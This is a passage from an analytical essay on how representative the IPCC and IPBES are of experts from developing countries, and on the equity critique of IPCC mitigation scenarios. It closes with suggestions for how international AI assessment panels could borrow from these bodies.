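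The fund is shrinking. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million francs and received 3.8 million, according to the IPCC, which left 14.7 million in reserve. At that rate the money would run out in late 2030. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes the decline partly to the loss of American contributions. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, expects to have enough money to finish the current reports, except in the worst cases.

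Foundations can help with the writing of assessments. Wellcome, a British charity, supports a scheme in which 57 early-career researchers from developing countries and economies in transition work as "chapter scientists", assisting lead authors from those countries. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the chapter scientists receive a stipend and equipment for 48 months, and travel to two authors' meetings a year.

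### From a quarter to about half

*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counted authors in the first four assessments. Europe and North America accounted for 73% of participation, and 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author. For the fifth assessment, IISD reported a developing-country share of about 30%. The share has risen since.

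| Assessment | Share of authors | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|
| First to fourth (1990–2007) | 27% | Everyone outside Europe and North America, including Japan and Australia |
| Fifth (2013–14) | About 30% | Developing countries and economies in transition |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 44% | The same |
| Seventh (due by 2029) | 51% | The same |
| Seventh, Tandon's count | 50% | Citizens of the Global South |
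| Seventh, Tandon's count | 42% | People who work in the Global South |

The increase is real, but the definitions used make it look larger than it is. The IPCC's figures include former communist countries in Europe, and Tandon's include China and South Korea. Leaving out the 29 authors at Chinese institutions lowers Tandon's figure from 42% to about 38%. Africa still has only around 70 authors, compared with more than 200 from Europe.

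Tandon could compare citizenship with workplace because the IPCC now lists both. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Counting by workplace can also overstate a country's representation. Thirteen authors work in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi citizens.

Across the IPCC's whole seventh assessment, the Global South's share falls by eight percentage points when people are counted by where they work. For the UN Panel, it falls by about 20 points, from 17 of the 40 members to nine. Some members' workplaces are unclear, but the Panel's drop would still be larger than the IPCC's even if all the Global South members among them worked in their home countries. Perhaps a 40-member panel draws mostly on people who have had international careers, while a body with 664 places can include more people from outside that group.

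The share of experts from developing countries also varies with a report's subject. In the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, they made up 36% of the team for the special report on oceans and ice and 56% of the team for the one on land, according to climatechange.ie's *Global experts selected for critical IPCC climate change reports*. One likely reason is that many countries have specialists in soil and farming, but few can afford polar expeditions.

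### Where the authors trained, and who is heard

Authors from different countries may have learned to think about a problem at the same institutions. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2015), by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, traced the careers of people who wrote about mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change, for the fifth assessment, and found that American and British institutions dominated their training. Only 7% worked for an international organisation at the time, but the World Bank and several UN bodies were among the ten institutions that most of them had passed through. According to the STEPS Centre's *Who writes international climate change reports?*, the 20 authors who most often wrote papers together had strong links to Stanford, an American national laboratory and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria.

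Corbera and colleagues concluded that wider geographic participation may broaden an assessment's viewpoints less than people had thought. In *Narrowing the Climate Field*, Hughes and Paterson (2017) also found that a small group of authors and institutions dominated that report. Hughes and Paterson had both worked on the earlier study, so this isn't independent confirmation. A doctorate from Stanford is weak evidence of what someone believes, since an Indian economist may learn a method there and spend her career criticising it. But authors with shared training are more likely to regard the same kinds of study as good evidence.

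Scientists appointed to an assessment don't always have influence in its meetings. Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman (2018) surveyed more than 100 women who had written for the IPCC. Many felt well treated and able to influence the text, while others said that some women went unheard. Nationality, race, discipline and command of English all affected whether women were heard. The survey covered only women and recorded their impressions, so it can't show how men from developing countries fared or whose paragraphs were kept.

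Nationality can also be the wrong measure of representation. *Authorship in IPCC AR5 and its implications for content* (Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford, 2011) examined the publications of 309 authors who were working on the fifth assessment's report on impacts. Nine had published on climate change and Indigenous populations, and they were writing for six of the 30 chapters.

### Where the climate scenarios come from

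The strongest evidence that including developing-country experts may not change an assessment's content comes from the mitigation report of the IPCC's sixth assessment. Experts from developing countries and economies in transition made up 41% of the report's team, according to the IPCC. But nearly all the scenarios they had to assess came from a few research groups in rich countries.

A mitigation scenario describes how the economy, energy use and emissions might develop if the world limited warming to a given level. Researchers produce these scenarios with integrated assessment models, computer programs that link the economy to energy, land use and the climate. The IPCC received 2,425 scenarios and kept 1,202. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) recount in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* that, to qualify, a scenario had to be based on a model, run until at least 2100 and include both energy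 and land use. A scenario that shared the mitigation effort fairly between countries but stopped in 2050 didn't qualify.

Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, analysed 556 of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. Two models, one from IIASA and one from Germany, supplied 49% of them. Brazil's COFFEE model supplied 6%, and European, American and Japanese models supplied nearly all the rest. IIASA also ran the database through which modelling groups submitted their scenarios. Gusheva et al. (2024) mention complaints that the database's templates favoured integrated assessment models and made it harder to submit results from other kinds of model.

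Yamina Saheb, a lead author of another chapter, told African Arguments (*Modelling injustice*) that people from the modelling groups' consortium also dominated the chapter that assessed the scenarios. If so, the same small community produced the scenarios and assessed them.

### What the scenarios project

In all 556 scenarios, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. The table gives average yearly income per person in the 1.5°C scenarios, in dollars at 2010 prices. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

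| | 2020 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| World average | $14,000 | $27,000 |
| North America | $55,000 | $72,000 |
| North American income as a multiple of African income | 18 | 8 |
| Difference between the two | $52,000 | $63,000 |

Whether inequality gets worse depends on the measure. In the scenarios, African incomes triple and the ratio between the two regions falls by more than half, but the gap in dollars grows, and the average African income in 2050 is still a third of the world average. Kanitkar and Jayaraman emphasise the continuing gap, and also find that none of the scenarios meets the UN's 2030 development goals even by 2050.

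In the scenarios, people in richer regions use more energy, and North Americans use more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than people in any developing region. Loosening the target from 1.5°C to 2°C lets the world emit more, and rich countries get much of the additional emissions. According to African Arguments, Africa would have to cut its emissions by about 80% by 2030, compared with 50–55% in Europe and North America. Developing countries would also remove most of the carbon dioxide taken out of the air, partly by using farmland for trees and energy crops, which raises the risk of hunger.

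These results come largely from the rule that emissions should be cut wherever it is cheapest. Suppose the world must cut 10 million tonnes of emissions, at a cost of $100 a tonne in a rich country or $20 a tonne in a poor one. The model puts every cut in the poor country, for $200 million instead of $1 billion. Both countries can benefit if the rich one pays, but the model projects the same emissions in each country even if the poor one bears the whole cost.

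Another cause is Negishi weighting, a method many modellers use to give more weight to the well-being of rich regions. Without it, a model that maximises the world's total well-being would move money from rich to poor, because an extra dollar does more good for a poor person. The method lets modellers study climate policy separately from global redistribution, but Kanitkar and Jayaraman object that it keeps income inequalities roughly as they are.

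Kanitkar and Jayaraman's figures for how much carbon dioxide each model removes, and where, allow a rough test of whether more models from the South would change the results. COFFEE, the Brazilian model, puts about 65% of the removal in developing countries, while the others put between 68% and 84% there. The Brazilian model is therefore the most favourable to developing countries on this measure, but only slightly. A single model is weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that the shared method matters more than where the modellers work. Kanitkar and colleagues also doubt that the modellers' location is the critical reason for the lack of equity.

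### The modellers' answer

IPCC authors had warned readers about some of this in their summary, which says that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity and that the IPCC is neutral about the assumptions behind them. Modellers add that a least-cost pathway doesn't set out who should pay. The abstract of *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* calls the sixth assessment's investment pathways "agnostic" about who should finance them, and the study works out each region's fair share separately.

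The warning had little effect on negotiators. The IPCC's most quoted result was that emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C. This is the median of 97 scenarios, 90% of which fall between 34% and 60%. At the UN climate conference of 2022, governments stated that limiting warming to 1.5°C "requires" a 43% cut. Kanitkar and Jayaraman object that the 97 scenarios aren't a random sample, so their median mostly reflects which groups submitted the most scenarios.

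*Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest response from modellers, and it addresses equity critics in general. Most of its 23 authors work in the North, and they acknowledge that this shapes what they notice. They accept that medians can hide important differences, and that working out fair shares afterwards can't fix a scenario that ignored fairness from the start. Youba Sokona, a co-author and former IPCC vice-chair from Mali, had earlier told *African Arguments* that such models "perpetuate a cycle of poverty".

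Pachauri and colleagues still defend the models, saying that they can include fairness when scenario designers ask for it and otherwise default to the lowest cost. They also point out that in the most widely used storyline, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has in recent history. By that comparison, the scenarios are optimistic, though far from just. Paying poor countries for cheap emissions cuts would also take transfers of hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, which voters in rich countries may refuse.

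Kanitkar and Jayaraman want the IPCC to go further and accept scenarios that have no such model behind them. In their alternative scenarios, rich countries cut emissions faster and poor ones get more time, while total emissions stay within almost the same limit. Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039 even for a 1.7°C target. These scenarios show that a fairer division is arithmetically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that any government would carry it out.

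The two sides disagree mainly about whether to repair the models or do without them. At an IPCC (2023) workshop in Bangkok, 94 experts from 47 countries had already discussed how to involve a wider range of people in building scenarios. Critics from the South were evidently heard, but only after the sixth assessment's figures had entered the negotiations.

### Did participation build trust in India and Brazil?

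India raised the scenarios at IPCC sessions in 2022, but Indian distrust of global climate science is much older. In 1991, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi attacked an American institute for treating methane from a poor farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from an American car in its estimates of national emissions.

The political scientist Frank Biermann interviewed Indian experts for *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?* (2001). He found that the global assessments of the 1990s had limited influence on them and recommended wider participation and more support for research in developing countries.

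A dispute over methane shows why the research mattered. American estimates, based largely on measurements elsewhere, put methane emissions from India's rice fields at around 37 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists measured the fields in 1991 and found about 4 million. An Indian on the author team could have questioned the higher figure, but replacing it required measurements from the fields.

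Brazil is a harder case for supporters of participation, because some officials there distrusted the IPCC even though Brazilians had taken part in it. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed Brazilian scientists and officials for *Trust Through Participation?* (2007) and related studies. She found that these officials suspected that scientists who had trained abroad, or worked closely with foreign colleagues, had adopted northern ways of seeing the problem.

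Both researchers did their interviews when the IPCC had far fewer authors from developing countries, so their findings may be out of date. But Indian researchers who knew the reports extremely well started the dispute over scenarios after developing countries' share of authors had reached 44%. Governments seem to trust an assessment more when they recognise their own situation in its numbers, and including more authors from developing countries can't ensure that by itself.

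### Equal seats on the biodiversity platform

IPBES has a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people, five from each of the UN's five regional groups. The panel oversees the assessments and chooses their authors, mostly from governments' nominees. Up to a fifth of the authors may be nominees of other organisations.

Equal seats for each region wouldn't suit every purpose. On the UN Panel, each regional group would have eight members. Western Europe and others would drop from 15 to eight, Asia-Pacific would lose two seats, and Africa, which already has eight, would gain none. Latin America would gain four. Eastern Europe, where few countries count as developing, would gain the most, with five.

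Equal regional shares do not produce balance in other respects. Jasper Montana and Maud Borie (2016) examined the interim expert panel and the one that governments elected in 2015. The regions had equal shares of the seats, but men and natural scientists still held too many for a body that had also promised balance in gender and discipline. Each region nominates its own candidates, so nobody is responsible for the overall mix, and the panel could end up with an ecologist from every region.

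In 2018, IPBES also published separate regional assessments for Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia, before its global assessment in 2019. A regional team can use local studies that a global chapter would mention only briefly. Early-career fellows join the chapter teams, with a more experienced author as mentor, and some later become authors.

The most unusual feature of IPBES is its procedures for Indigenous and local knowledge. Under a formal approach adopted in 2017, authors meet Indigenous peoples and local communities at several stages of an assessment so that the communities can discuss the questions, contribute knowledge and comment on drafts. Authors are supposed to get a community's informed consent before using its knowledge. The meetings bring in evidence that never appears in journals, such as a fishing community's memory of which species have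 disappeared. The process is slow, though, and one community's experience can be hard to combine with global data.

### Services or contributions?

In 2018 Sandra Díaz, an Argentine ecologist, and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that assessments use the term "nature's contributions to people". The established term was "ecosystem services", meaning the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or pollination. They argued that ecologists and economists had dominated research on ecosystem services, leaving too little room for other social sciences and for Indigenous and local knowledge. They listed 18 kinds of contribution, some of which can harm people, and said that culture affects how people see all of them.

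The change also had political causes. When governments negotiated IPBES's conceptual framework in 2013, Bolivia objected to treating nature as a supplier of services, and the framework came to include "Mother Earth" alongside more scientific terms. Because governments have to approve such texts, Bolivia was able to change the vocabulary at least as much as the scientists did.

Leon Braat, the editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied in a 2018 editorial with five reasons why his journal would have rejected the paper. He had the journal's reputation to defend, but he knew the literature. He argued that research on ecosystem services already covered culture and many kinds of value, and that Díaz and colleagues had described an outdated version of it.

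Later results support both to some extent. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 used the older idea and found that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 services it examined. The IPBES assessment of 2019 used the new one and found declines in 14 of 18 kinds of contribution since 1970. The new term didn't change that message much. But the 2019 assessment also found that nature was generally declining more slowly on Indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere. It had deliberately looked for such evidence, which suggests that the procedures for finding it added more than the new name.

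### What AI assessments could borrow

The easiest improvement would be to publish each author's citizenship and employer, which neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel does for everyone. The comparison with climate assessments applies fully here, because these details are no more secret for an AI researcher than for a climate scientist.

Travel money is also affordable. At the IPCC's standard rate, one journey for each of the UN Panel's 17 members from the Global South would cost 68,000 francs. Help with writing would probably be more useful than travel money, because the members do most of their work online. The chapter scientists' 48-month posts suit a cycle of six or seven years, but the UN Panel wrote its first report in about three months. Its assistants would therefore need to know the field already and be in post before drafting begins. The Panel should also avoid depending on a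 fund like the IPCC's, which had received only 19% of its 2026 budget when officials met in Bonn that year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

The dispute over scenarios suggests that assessments should look closely at who produces their evidence. AI assessments also depend on a few sources for some of their evidence. The Safety Report and the UN Panel both relied on the same study of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and a handful of groups write the most widely used tests. An assessment could list the main sources behind each chapter, with their countries and funders, as Kanitkar and colleagues did for the scenarios. Readers could then see when many citations come from only a few groups.

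Building more such groups is harder for AI. A university in Rio could develop COFFEE because energy statistics are mostly public and scientists need no one's permission to study the atmosphere. A university that wants to study a frontier model before its release needs the developer's permission, and the company keeps the data on how people use the model. Few places in the world could do this research even with permission. Researchers can test open models in local languages or survey informal workers without any company's consent, and this work is a closer counterpart to the Indian methane measurements.

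Assessments should present headline numbers together with their assumptions. If the UN Panel published a median forecast of jobs lost to AI, officials would quote the median and drop the range, as negotiators did with the 43%. If the forecast assumed that every country adopts AI at the American rate, the panel should say so in the same sentence as the number. Quoting the number alone would do less damage than in climate policy, at least for now, because governments have no AI treaty to copy it into.

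Regional reports like those of IPBES would give more people from developing countries control of a text than a few extra seats on a panel of 40 would. IPBES assessments take about three years, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and by then every model in a report on AI capabilities would be obsolete. The format better suits subjects that change more slowly, such as schools, informal work and the languages people speak. A team in Dakar could write about these for West Africa and update the sections on AI models each year.

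AI bodies have more reason to leave out government approval than any other feature of these assessments. Approval gave Bolivia real influence and gives governments a stake in the result, but it also lets one government delay a report. Governments could instead send their questions before writing begins, and the authors could publish short replies saying which ones they took up and why. Members of the Group of 77 would then have a written answer to the question Uruguay asked on their behalf, about how the UN Panel would bring in local context, and could check that answer against the next report.
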